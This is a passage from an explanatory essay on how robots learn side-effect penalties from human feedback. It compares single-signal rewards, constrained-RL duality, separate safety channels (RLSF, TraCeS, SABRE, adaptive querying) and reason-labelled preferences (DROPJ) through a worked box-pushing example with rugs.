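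If the totals are right, the robot can choose well even when it is wrong about the causes. For the owner who values the routes at −20, −19 and −16, a robot that believes route A takes 20 steps and harms nothing has misattributed half the penalty, but it still picks route C. The mistake would matter if the owner took the rug away, but this argument is about a house that doesn't change. Knox and Stone require only that the learned function rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer does, even if its numbers differ from the trainer's.

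A single signal is also easy to give. In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, nine people used two keys to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, while the four other methods in the comparison averaged five or fewer. Some of those methods eventually reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Nineteen other people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest. These results show that people can teach quickly with one signal. However, the researchers had told both groups to aim for the highest score, and there were no side effects to object to, so the experiments didn't test how well one signal works when it mixes two kinds of disapproval.

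Asking trainers for more detail may not always produce better information. Knox and Stone expect that trainers will sometimes know an action was bad without being able to say why, and a required reason label would then record a guess. It is less certain that using one signal saves effort. Yu and colleagues' participants found it no harder to rate progress alone than to give an ordinary rating, so a second question might add little work for the trainer.

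### Turning a limit into part of the reward

Some owners would rather cap the penalty than set an exchange rate between penalty and speed. For example, an owner might want the fastest delivery with an expected penalty of at most 5 points per trip. A result from optimisation theory shows that one reward can often express this goal, even though it seems to need two separate objectives.

The method penalizes side effects instead of forbidding them. It replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the side-effect penalty and the multiplier λ is the weight on each point of penalty. With the right λ, the best value the agent can reach under the combined reward, plus λ times the limit on the penalty, equals the best value it could reach under the original reward while staying within that limit. This equality is called strong duality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain,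 Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that it holds in reinforcement learning if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy keeps the expected penalty strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and expected penalty both lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs.

Route C has no penalty, so it is well within the limit of 5. Route B has a penalty of exactly 5 and takes 14 steps. The robot can do better by tossing a coin to choose between A and C. Its expected penalty is then half of A's 10, or 5, and its average trip takes 13 steps, halfway between A's 10 and C's 16. Choosing A more than half the time would break the limit.

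To find the price, add λ times the penalty to the number of steps on each route:

| λ | Route A (10 + 10λ) | Route B (14 + 5λ) | Route C (16) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 16.5 | 16 | A |
| 0.6 | 16 | 17 | 16 | A and C |
| 0.7 | 17 | 17.5 | 16 | C |

At λ = 0.6, routes A and C tie at 16. Subtracting λ times the limit (0.6 × 5 = 3) gives 13, the same as the best average under the limit. A single reward of −1 per step and −0.6 per point of penalty therefore has the same optimal value as the two-part instruction.

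However, when the penalty's weight is 0.6, the coin toss is optimal under this reward, but so is taking route A every day, which would incur twice the allowed penalty. At any lower weight the robot always takes A, and at any higher weight it always takes C. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved that every policy that is best under the limit is also best under the correctly weighted reward, but that a policy that is best under that reward may not be best under the limit. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. The only weights that make the right policy optimal also make every other policy optimal.

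They solve this by adjusting the weight on the penalty while the agent works. The weight rises after the agent exceeds the limit and falls after it stays below. On the three routes, this would eventually make the robot alternate between A and C. But to adjust the weight, the robot needs the penalty for each trip separately from the task reward, and a single-channel learner doesn't have it.

Another approach does work with a single reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the two problems have exactly the same solution if the objective includes a suitable term that makes the best policy unique. A common choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and the same penalty weight of 0.6, the robot takes A and C on 42 per cent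 of trips each and B on the other 16 per cent. Its expected penalty is exactly 5, and the average trip takes about 13.2 steps, slightly more than with the coin toss.

An owner may also dislike the coin toss, since it sends the box over the delicate rug on half of all trips. If the owner wants the same route every day with a penalty of at most 5, B is the right route. Without the entropy bonus, no value of λ makes B the best route, because B beats A only when λ is above 0.8 and beats C only when λ is below 0.4.

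The result also depends on a fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must respect its limit under every set of transition probabilities in a range. The constrained problem and the version that replaces the limit with a weighted penalty then have different optimal values. The two values are equal when the range contains only one environment.

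Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a suitable penalty for side effects exists. A trainer's approvals may not reflect that penalty, especially if the trainer thinks in terms of a limit and has never considered how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid scuffing a rug.

### Evidence from demonstrations

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learner benefits from treating a limit as a separate constraint rather than as part of the reward. Their agent knows its task reward and sees demonstrations by an expert who pursues that reward while respecting an unstated limit. Earlier methods find the limit with three nested searches for the penalty function, the multiplier, and a policy that does the task within the limit.

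The researchers proved that the learner doesn't need to search for a multiplier if it can freely scale its penalty function. On the three routes, penalties of 10 and 5 with a multiplier of 0.6 produce the same reward as penalties of 6 and 3 with no multiplier. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from demonstrations). The reward has the form r − c, where r is known and the learner learns only c.

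They compared this simpler approach with MECL, an established method that uses an explicit multiplier, on five simulated bodies: an ant, a half-cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the limits kept the body out of certain horizontal positions. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. They trained each method five times per task and combined the results using four summary statistics.

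| Version | Reward before violation, compared with MECL | Violations, compared with MECL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Generally higher, but not always significantly | Significantly fewer on three of the four statistics |
| With added refinements | Significantly higher on all four statistics | Significantly fewer on three of the four statistics |

The results were less clear for individual tasks. In three of the five, at least one version earned clearly more reward than MECL without clearly more violations. In the other two, the ranges overlapped on both measures. In further half-cheetah tests, 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations broke the limit. Both the refined version and MECL kept violations near zero, but the refined version earned significantly more reward only in the 20 per cent case.

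Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better. They used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from MECL's, and MECL performed poorly when they rebuilt it on theirs. One of their refinements also partly restored the separation by giving the agent one value estimate for the task and another for the penalty. This didn't help by itself, but it improved results slightly when they also reset part of the network periodically.

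This evidence comes from demonstrations rather than approval. A demonstration shows an acceptable way to do the whole task, whereas disapproval rejects a single action. These agents also received the task reward separately, so they never had to decide whether disapproval was about slow work or damage. The experiments support the claim that an agent can train well on a single reward that includes the penalty, but they don't test whether it could learn that reward from mixed approval signals.

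*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up with a small driving robot, shows how much a known task reward can matter. In simulation, one agent was given a reward for speed, learned a correction from demonstrations of driving in the right-hand lane, and acted on the two combined into a single reward. It drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane as an agent with the speed reward alone. Another agent also acted on a single reward but had to learn all of it from the demonstrations. It mostly kept to the lane but hardly moved forward.

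### Trainers who follow different rules

A single-channel learner needs some rule for interpreting the signal, and people don't all use the signal in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, some mostly punished, and some gave little feedback. In other research they cover, the meaning of a trainer's silence depended on what the experimenters had told the trainer. They also describe simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues in which an algorithm's success at learning depended critically on whether the feedback matched the kind it assumed.

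One response is to design an algorithm that tolerates several kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered three kinds of feedback on an action: whether it fits the target policy, its immediate reward, and its advantage. They found that the COACH algorithm can behave suboptimally with all three, but proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with each. Another response is to have the agent learn what its trainer's signals mean. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, note that designers usually fix these meanings in advance, but that some newer systems learn them.

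These methods can handle differences in how people express a judgement, but they can't recover what the judgement left out. If the box's owner judges only where the box is, as many of Ho and colleagues' trainers did with the dog, the signals contain no information about progress. The agent would have to learn about the task from something else, such as a reward of −1 per step from the designer.

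## The case for a separate side-effect penalty

If the designer can write a task reward of −1 per step, the box's owner doesn't need to comment on speed. The owner can comment only on damage, and the robot can learn a side-effect penalty from those comments and store it separately from the task reward. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed this design in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, and their 2022 paper, the source of the box-pushing example, extends it.

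The alternative to a separate penalty is to rewrite the agent's reward whenever someone reports damage. According to the 2020 paper, a rewrite could corrupt the part of the reward that makes the agent good at its job, so the operator would probably have to withdraw the agent and test it again. That would be expensive for a self-driving car whose developers have already tested how it yields to pedestrians. A separate penalty leaves the tested part of the reward unchanged, and the agent can keep working while it learns.

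The method has three steps. The agent collects judgements about side effects, fits a penalty function to them, and plans a new policy from the original task model and the new penalty. (The planning step ranks the task first, with slack as a cap on lost speed.)

All this depends on the researchers' assumption that the task model contains everything the job requires, so that the route that looks fastest really is fastest. They also assume that side effects are undesirable but not catastrophic, follow immediately from an action, and depend on features the agent can observe. A scuffed rug fits these assumptions, but a rug that survives one crossing and not ten doesn't, because no single crossing causes the damage.

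### From judgements to a penalty function

Ideally, the agent would pick a state and an action at random, and the person would reply with the exact penalty. Few owners could give an exact penalty for a scuffed rug, so the researchers also tested simpler kinds of feedback. With these, an acceptable action gets a penalty of 0 and an unacceptable one gets a fixed penalty k, which they set to 10.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent records |
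|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | Rejects any action with a side effect | k for mild and severe effects alike |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | k for severe effects, 0 for mild ones |
| Corrections | Watches the agent follow its task policy, stops it at an unacceptable action and names a better one | 0 for the named action, k for every other action in that state |
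| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | k wherever the agent's own policy would have acted differently, 0 elsewhere |

The agent extends these records to situations nobody has judged by training a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box-pushing task, the forest uses two features of the state: whether the agent is pushing the box and what surface it is on. A rejection at one corner of a rug therefore raises the predicted penalty everywhere on that kind of rug. This is easy to learn because there are only three kinds of surface, so the two features have six combinations.

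A fixed k discards information about severity. Under strict approval, both rugs in the three-route example get a penalty of 10. This does no harm while route C is open, because the robot can take the bare floor. If route C is blocked, routes A and B look equally bad, and the robot drags the box over the delicate rug on route A because that route is faster. Under lenient approval, the robot correctly prefers the sturdier rug on route B when C is blocked, but it also takes B when C is open, because both routes seem harmless and B is two steps shorter.

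### What the simulated trainers achieved

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on five box-pushing layouts and five driving layouts, each a 15-by-15 grid. In the driving task, the task penalty is 2 for a slow move and 1 for a fast one. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which adds a side-effect penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. An oracle that knows the true side-effect penalties stood in for the person and answered up to 7,000 queries.

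When the agent could avoid all side effects, corrections needed the fewest queries. Each correction gives the agent an acceptable action and a label for every alternative, but a person would have to watch constantly to provide it. Strict approval and exact penalties both reduced the damage substantially within 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because it gave no information about mild effects.

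Demonstrations were the least reliable form of feedback, though still better than none, and adding more did not always help. They included too few examples of harmful actions and no information about places the demonstrator never went.

The researchers then removed every box-pushing path that avoided both rugs. Strict approval now did worse, as we would expect from the three-route arithmetic, and demonstrations caught up with the other methods.

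All of this feedback is useful only if the agent can perceive what the person is objecting to. As the first section described, the box-pushing agent learned less well without the surface type. In principle, the penalty could even make matters worse. Suppose the oracle rejects 30 per cent of pushing moves because they cross a rug. A forest whose only input is whether the agent is pushing will predict an average penalty of 3 for every push. The total is then 30 for the ten pushes on route A and 48 for the sixteen on route C, so the learned penalty is lower for route A, which crosses the delicate rug. Similarly, the car couldn't distinguish a puddle from a dry road when speed was its only feature.

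### The assumption that every objection is about damage

The agent adds every disapproval to the side-effect penalty because the designer decided in advance that disapproval refers to side effects. The method does not determine what each disapproval was about. The experiments could not reveal a problem with that decision because the oracle objected only to side effects, whereas a real owner might also object to other things.

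This problem especially affects approval feedback because the agent asks about random actions, many of which are bad for the task. If the goal is up and to the right, two of the four moves take the box away from it. An owner who objects to both poor task performance and side effects will reject those moves even on bare floor. If the forest uses only pushing and surface type as inputs, it will average these answers and give pushing on bare floor a penalty of 5.

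To see the effect on the robot's choice, suppose that four of the ten steps on route A cross the rug, and charge the penalty at every step, as the paper does:

| What the owner rejects | Route A: 4 steps on rug, 6 on floor | Route C: 16 steps on floor |
|---|---|---|
| Only rug crossings | 4 × 10 + 6 × 0 = 40 | 16 × 0 = 0 |
| Rug crossings and poor progress | 4 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 70 | 16 × 5 = 80 |

In the second row, the robot still correctly rates the rug as worse than the floor. But the false penalty on the floor adds up over the longer route, so crossing the rug appears to do less damage overall.

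Corrections partly avoid this problem because the agent is following its best policy for the task when the person interrupts. If the agent is already making the fastest available move, the person is unlikely to be objecting to slowness. However, the agent also assigns k to every move the person did not name. For example, if an owner steers the box around the left side of a rug, the agent treats the bare floor on the right as forbidden too, which the owner did not intend.

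Demonstrations have the same weakness because the agent counts even harmless differences from its own plan as side effects. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* acknowledges that a state may have several acceptable actions and that rejecting all but one introduces bias. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), later methods for learning constraints from experts similarly try to assign low cost to the expert's behaviour and high cost to that of any other feasible policy.

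The agent could already catch some of these errors by consulting its trusted task model. If the demonstrator's move was just as fast as the agent's, the difference may mean nothing. If it was slower, the demonstrator may have given up time to protect something, so a side effect is a more reasonable guess. Bobu and colleagues applied a similar check to pushes on a robot arm, but Saisubramanian and colleagues' method treats equally fast and slower moves alike.

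A designer could reply that the agent should ask a narrower question. If it asks "Would this damage anything?" instead of "Is this a good move?", the owner has less reason to mention speed. Yu and colleagues' tea-making study suggests that people can keep to a narrow question, since raters who were asked only about progress mostly ignored the dropped cup. But the study did not test whether people can ignore slow work when judging damage.

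The reply is most convincing when the question is about a visible event, such as whether the box touched the rug. But a designer who knows to ask about the rug has already anticipated that side effect, and the method is meant to find the ones nobody anticipated. Asking whether a move is "acceptable" could reveal a scratched door the designer never thought of, but someone could equally answer no out of impatience. So the designer has to choose between a question too narrow to reveal new harms and one broad enough to also pick up complaints about the task.

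Even when complaints about task performance are mistaken for complaints about side effects, keeping the penalty separate limits the harm. The task reward is unchanged, so the robot can still identify the fastest route, and the cap on lost speed limits how much mistaken penalties can slow it. In single-channel learning, the same mistake could change what the robot learns the task to be. The cap limits only the owner's lost time and does not protect the rug.

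### Labelling segments as safe or unsafe

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask the evaluator only whether the agent's behavior is safe. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), gives the agent its task reward and a limit on total cost. The evaluator sees a whole run and then labels each segment "safe" or "unsafe", with a segment counting as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The researchers chose this rule because they expected less consistent labels from evaluators who counted unsafe states or relied on an overall impression.

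The label doesn't identify the unsafe moment. One approach would be to estimate the probability that each state is safe and multiply these probabilities to get the probability for the segment. Over long segments the product nearly vanishes, which makes training unstable: a thousand states at 0.99 each give about 0.00004. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every state in it and trains an ordinary classifier. The best estimate of the probability that action a is safe in state s is then

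p(s, a) = d_g(s, a) / (d_g(s, a) + d_b(s, a))

where d_g is how often the pair occurs in safe segments and d_b is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The agent assigns a cost of 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Harmful actions appear only in unsafe segments, so they always get a cost. Harmless actions can get one too if they often appear in the same segments as harmful ones. If a strip of bare floor beside the rug appears in 10 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, p is 0.25 and the robot treats the strip as unsafe. So even when feedback is only about safety, the robot still has to work out what caused it. At least here, the mistakes are on the side of caution. The researchers prove that, if the feedback covers every state, a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. Shorter segments reduce the error but require more labels.

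Long segments can also all receive the same label. In the simulated driving tasks, the untrained car was so dangerous that any long segment would have been labeled unsafe, and the agent would have learned nothing from the labels. The researchers therefore used single-step segments for those tasks. RLSF limits the number of queries by selecting only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states, so queries become rarer as training goes on.

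Two of the methods compared with RLSF differ in whether they separate safety from task reward. Under SIM, a run counts as good only if it earned enough reward and stayed within the cost limit, which merges the two objectives. SDM the labels runs as good or bad on safety alone and adds the task reward separately. An automated script supplied the labels from the true cost. The table gives the reward, then the share of steps that broke the safety rule, for three of the 11 benchmark tasks.

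| Task | Merged (SIM) | Separate (SDM) | RLSF | True cost known, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 22.3; 35.2% | 36.2; 11.4% | 36.4; 1.9% | 45.3; 0.4% |
| Car Circle | 6.3; 4.5% | 5.2; 6.2% | 9.4; 0.5% | 14.3; 0.8% |
| Half-cheetah | 257; 0% | 3,032; 59.4% | 2,113; 0.1% | 2,787; 0.4% |

Separate signals did not consistently beat merged ones. SDM did better on Point Circle and slightly worse on Car Circle, and on the half-cheetah it earned far more reward by breaking the rule more than half the time. RLSF did much better overall, even though the other two methods received labels for every run. But RLSF also learned a cost for individual actions and used an algorithm that enforced the limit, so its advantage may not come from separation. These results suggest that a separate safety signal helps only if the agent uses it well.

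### Coarser labels and rare disasters

RLSF assumes the designer knows the limit on total cost. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) drop this assumption in *TraCeS*, where the evaluator only accepts or rejects a run or an initial part of it. Their model estimates, step by step, the probability that the run is still acceptable. If one step lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.3, that step gets a large share of the blame. The agent turns these drops into costs and learns to avoid them.

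TraCeS needed fewer labelled runs than RLSF in six of the eight tasks used to compare them. On one version of Car Circle, TraCeS earned a reward of 17.4 from about 4,000 labelled runs, while RLSF earned 14.3 from about 7,500, and only TraCeS stayed within the cost limit. On a simulated walker, RLSF earned more reward and incurred far less cost, but it used nearly three times as many labels.

Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a human annotator watched a simulated half-cheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per training attempt, TraCeS avoided falls more often than RLSF. The test is a useful check that the method can learn from a real person, but the researchers had switched off the task reward and the annotator was looking only for falls, so the annotator had no reason to penalize slow work.

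Another option is to ask which of two runs was safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, combine such comparisons with labels for safe and unsafe runs. They argue that the standard Bradley–Terry model for comparisons can put runs in the right order and still underestimate rare disasters. Suppose nine trips do no damage and the tenth does 60 points of damage. The average is 6, which breaks a limit of 5. A model that gives the tenth trip only 20 points still ranks it last, but puts the average at 2, which is wrongly within the limit.

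To fix this, they train the model to place unsafe runs well above the safety threshold instead of just over it. In simulated benchmarks, they report better safety and more reward than earlier methods. Their argument also shows that a separate channel can misjudge danger in either direction, since RLSF's segment labels exaggerate it and comparisons can understate it.

### Asking before acting

RLSF and TraCeS learn from runs that have already happened, so a side effect such as a dirty rug may already have occurred. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) aim to avoid any unsafe action during training. Their example is a vacuum robot that should not roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or suck up its owner's possessions. Between runs, the robot can ask whether an action would be safe in any state it has already seen.

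The SABRE algorithm starts with a set of possible safety rules and discards those that contradict the owner's answers. The robot follows a policy only if it is safe under every remaining rule. To learn more, it temporarily replaces the task reward with a reward for reaching states that are safe under some remaining rules but not others, and asks the owner about them. After this exploration, it looks for the policy that does the task best among those verified as safe.

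Suppose the box-pushing robot has narrowed the possibilities to two rules: either only the delicate rug is off limits, or both rugs are. Both rules forbid the delicate rug, so the robot stays off it without asking. Only one forbids the sturdier rug, so the robot pushes the box up to that rug's edge and later asks whether it may continue, which lets it find out without dirtying either rug.

The researchers prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action in training and, with high probability, ends with a policy close to the best safe one. The proof requires that the true rule is among the candidates, that the robot starts with at least one policy it knows to be safe, and that the owner's answers are correct. If the owner answers "unsafe" because a detour over bare floor is slow, the robot discards the true rule, and no later answer can restore it. The guarantee therefore requires the owner to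 judge safety alone. It also does not cover the 10 per cent error rate used in the first section.

For the vacuum robot, the policy known to be safe could be to stay still, and an agent trained only to avoid penalties might never do anything else. *RLVP* (2026) tested training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome. The penalty came from automatic checks, not from people. Task success fell to zero in every training run. A separate side-effect penalty can influence how an agent does its task, but the agent needs another incentive to do the task at all.

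### Choosing which question to ask

The kinds of feedback discussed so far differ in how much they reveal and how much work they demand of the person. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose among them as it learns. The agent groups states with similar features and asks more questions in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks the feedback format f with the highest score:

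ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the burden on the person, and V_f measures how far the agent's predictions still differ from the feedback after it has learned from format f. The first term favours formats that are likely to get an answer, place little burden on the person and are easy to learn from. The second term favours formats the agent has rarely tried. In it, t is the number of rounds so far, n_f is the number of times the agent has received feedback in format f, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

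The options include approval, corrections, demonstrations, and versions of approval and corrections in which the person also says whether an unacceptable action is mildly or severely harmful. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2024), compared how well an agent predicted side effects after learning from each format. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without breaking vases. Breaking a vase on carpet was a mild side effect, and breaking one on a hard floor was severe. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of predicted side effects that were real with the share of real side effects that the agent predicted.

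| Feedback | Mild effects | Severe effects | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.00 | 0.40 | 73.9% |
| Approval with severity | 0.00 | 0.40 | 73.9% |
| Corrections | 0.00 | 0.60 | 83.0% |
| Corrections with severity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70.8% |
| Agent's choice of format | 0.85 | 0.82 | 95.7% |

Adding severity gave corrections a perfect score in this test but did not improve approval, which the researchers say needs many more examples. Letting the agent choose the feedback format worked well, though not as well as always using corrections with severity, which require a person to supervise the robot's moves. Demonstrations may have scored poorly partly because of harmless differences. The simulated demonstrator chose at random among safe actions, favouring the better ones, so it sometimes differed from the robot by chance, and the robot recorded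 each such difference as a severe side effect.

In the later paper's four simulated tasks, the adaptive agent caused about as little damage as the best alternative method, or less, but its task performance suffered. In a version of the vase task where some damage was unavoidable, its average task cost was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for an agent that ignored side effects and 54.5 for one that knew the true penalties. It may have been more cautious than necessary, although the 54.5 figure has a standard error of 6.7. The agent planned with a weighted sum that counted one point of penalty the same as one point of task cost, so learning the penalty separately did not commit the designer to ranking one objective above the other.

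The researchers also tried using a person's gaze as feedback, which fits the assumption about damage least well. If an action's outcome doesn't match where the person is looking, the agent labels the action unacceptable, although people look at things for many reasons. In the workshop paper's test on the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, gaze gave high overall accuracy but an F1 score of zero for severe effects. There were about 300,000 harmless states and 4,000 severe ones, so a model that always predicted "harmless" would have been right almost 99 per cent of the time.

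The scoring formula needs realistic values for the burden each format places on people, but the values used were assumptions. The workshop paper set the burden at 9 for plain approval and 7 for approval with severity, although approval with severity requires everything plain approval does and more. Both papers also assumed that people's answers are always accurate, and the later one leaves user studies to future work. Such studies would need to measure how often annoyance at slow work affects each kind of answer, because the formula has no term for it.

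## The case for asking the reason behind each judgement

Saisubramanian and colleagues' agent treats every disapproval as a complaint about damage, even if the owner was only impatient. It could instead let the owner judge the whole performance and ask each time for a reason label, a short tag recording what prompted the judgement.

In the first section, the robot learned nothing when its trainer disapproved of a poor move on the rug, because the task-only, rug-only and either-fault trainers all object to that move. The same disapproval becomes informative if the trainer labels it with a reason, either "rug" or "progress". For example, a trainer with one concern might name it nine times in ten, while an either-fault trainer names each half the time. If the robot starts by giving each trainer a probability of one third and the first label is "rug", the weights are 0.1 for task-only, 0.9 for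 rug-only and 0.5 for either-fault, which rescale to about 0.07, 0.60 and 0.33. If the next poor move on the rug gets the label "progress", the probabilities become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The either-fault trainer is now the most probable, although the robot has never made a good move on the rug or a poor one off it.

### Two questions about safety, then a preference

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used reason labels to teach a simulated car to race. The car should cover as much new track as it can while staying off the grass. It starts with no task reward, so people's judgements have to teach it both how to drive and what to avoid. The method, DROPJ, has four steps:

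1. A neural network learns a simulator of the game from 600 recorded drives.
2. A person drives in this simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. A person compares pairs of short clips from those drives, and a reward model learns from the answers.
4. The car drives by imagining 15 possible sequences of actions, starting the one with the highest predicted reward, and planning again after four steps.

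For each pair, the person first says whether clip 1 is safe and then whether clip 2 is safe. Only if both are safe does the person say which is better. The answers determine a label, μ, which is the target for the model's probability that clip 1 is better. The researchers usually gave safety reasons a weight of 1 and all other reasons, which they call default reasons, a weight of 0.75:

| Clip 1 safe? | Clip 2 safe? | Better clip | Label μ |
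|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Clip 1 | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Clip 2 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 |

People never have to write a reason, because their answers imply it. Asking about damage before speed should also reduce misattribution, since people have already had a chance to object to the damage when they compare speed.

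### How a label becomes a difference in reward

The reward model scores each step of a clip and adds up the scores. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the gap g, which is clip 1's total minus clip 2's, into a probability that clip 1 is better:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Training adjusts the scores to bring p close to μ. The gap that matches a label exactly is g = ln(μ / (1 − μ)). For a label of 0.75, this is ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite gap matches a label of 1. As the gap widens, p gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, so training can always improve the fit by widening the gap.

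Suppose the box's owner compares clips of the robot in this way. If both clips show bare floor, the faster one should end up with 1.1 more reward. If one clip shows the box on the rug, training keeps pushing its reward further below that of the bare-floor clip.

Without reason labels, both comparisons would be labelled 1, and training would widen both gaps. An ordinary preference already counts against the rug, so the reason label mainly reduces the influence of preferences about speed.

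### Less driving on grass, at some cost in speed

The researchers compared DROPJ with two versions that collected preferences without reasons, one of which let people call two clips equal. All three used 500 comparisons. Answers took an average of 7.88 seconds with reasons and 7.36 seconds in the version that allowed ties, so giving reasons added about four minutes to an hour's work.

The small difference may partly reflect the choice of clips. The driver had left the road on purpose, and people answer the third question only when both clips are safe. Of 600 pairs that two people labelled, both skipped 172, and 325 of the other 428 contained unsafe driving. An owner whose robot rarely damages anything would have to answer all three questions nearly every time.

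The car trained with reasons spent less time on the grass than the cars trained without reasons, both in the version without ties (p = 0.0036) and in the version with ties (p = 0.0215). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. The car trained with reasons slowed down for bends that the others often took too fast, but it earned a lower return (the score under the game's own rules) than the version with ties (p = 0.0058).

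*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier conference paper on the same method by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, reports the average results. With both weights at 1, which is effectively the version with ties and no reasons, the return was 2,423 and the car spent 6.3 per cent of its steps on grass. Reducing the default weight to 0.75 lowered the return to 2,097 and the time on grass to zero.

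The significance tests compared ten drives by the best model of each kind. They are good evidence that those models drove differently, but they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone labelled new clips and trained the models again.

### Does safety take priority?

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives if the safety weight is higher than the default weight and both are above 0.5. The proof uses the fact that each comparison affects training in proportion to |p − μ|, the distance between the model's prediction p and the label μ. When the model is undecided (p = 0.5), this distance is 0.5 for a safety label of 1 and 0.25 for a default label of 0.75.

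Safety comparisons have more influence while the model is undecided, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished model will put safety first. Each safety comparison loses influence as the model learns to predict it, and many comparisons about speed can outweigh a few about safety.

The conference paper's own results include exceptions. These are the shares of steps that the car spent on grass for every tested pair of weights that meets the theorem's condition:

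| Default weight | Safety weight 0.75 | Safety weight 0.9 | Safety weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | – | 11.7% | 0% |
| 0.9 | – | – | 1.1% |

In all three cases with a safety weight below 1, the car drove on grass more than the 6.3 per cent recorded when safety had no extra weight. This is probably because a weight of 0.9 sets a target gap of only ln 9, or about 2.2, and training then works against any wider gap. For this car, removing the limit on the safety gap seems to have mattered more than ranking the two weights correctly.

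Even with a safety weight of 1, the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips is finite when training stops. Suppose the trained box-pushing model assigns a 99 per cent probability to a clip on bare floor being better than one on the rug. The gap is then ln 99, or about 4.6, while a fast clip is worth 1.1 more than a slow one. If crossing the rug for one clip lets the robot turn five slow clips into fast ones, it gains 5.5 and loses 4.6, so it crosses the rug. DROPJ has combined the reasons into a single reward again, and how much speed it takes to outweigh a rug crossing depends on when training stopped. Strictly ranking safety above task performance would rule out this trade. The racing car had fewer chances to make such trades, because it planned only 15 steps ahead and a clip lasted 20.

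DROPJ also loses information when both clips are unsafe. It labels the pair 0.5, the same as two equally good clips. A method with a separate penalty could have recorded both as harmful. If one clip shows the box on the delicate rug and the other on the sturdier one, the robot learns from the label that they are equally bad, and nobody asks the owner which is worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues avoided some misleading ties by having people skip certain pairs, such as a pair where one car returns to the road while the other stays on the grass.

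The stored labels preserve most of the reasons. If the owner sends the rug away to be cleaned, the designer can't remove the rug's influence from the existing reward model, but can delete the comparisons labelled 0 or 1, which were about safety, and train a new model without asking the owner anything more.

### Mistaken reasons

To test how well the method tolerates errors, the researchers changed 60 per cent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. Both versions without reasons drove much worse. DROPJ's return fell less, and the car still spent almost no time on grass. Errors about speed can only move a label between 0.25 and 0.75, so they never have the full weight of a safety label.

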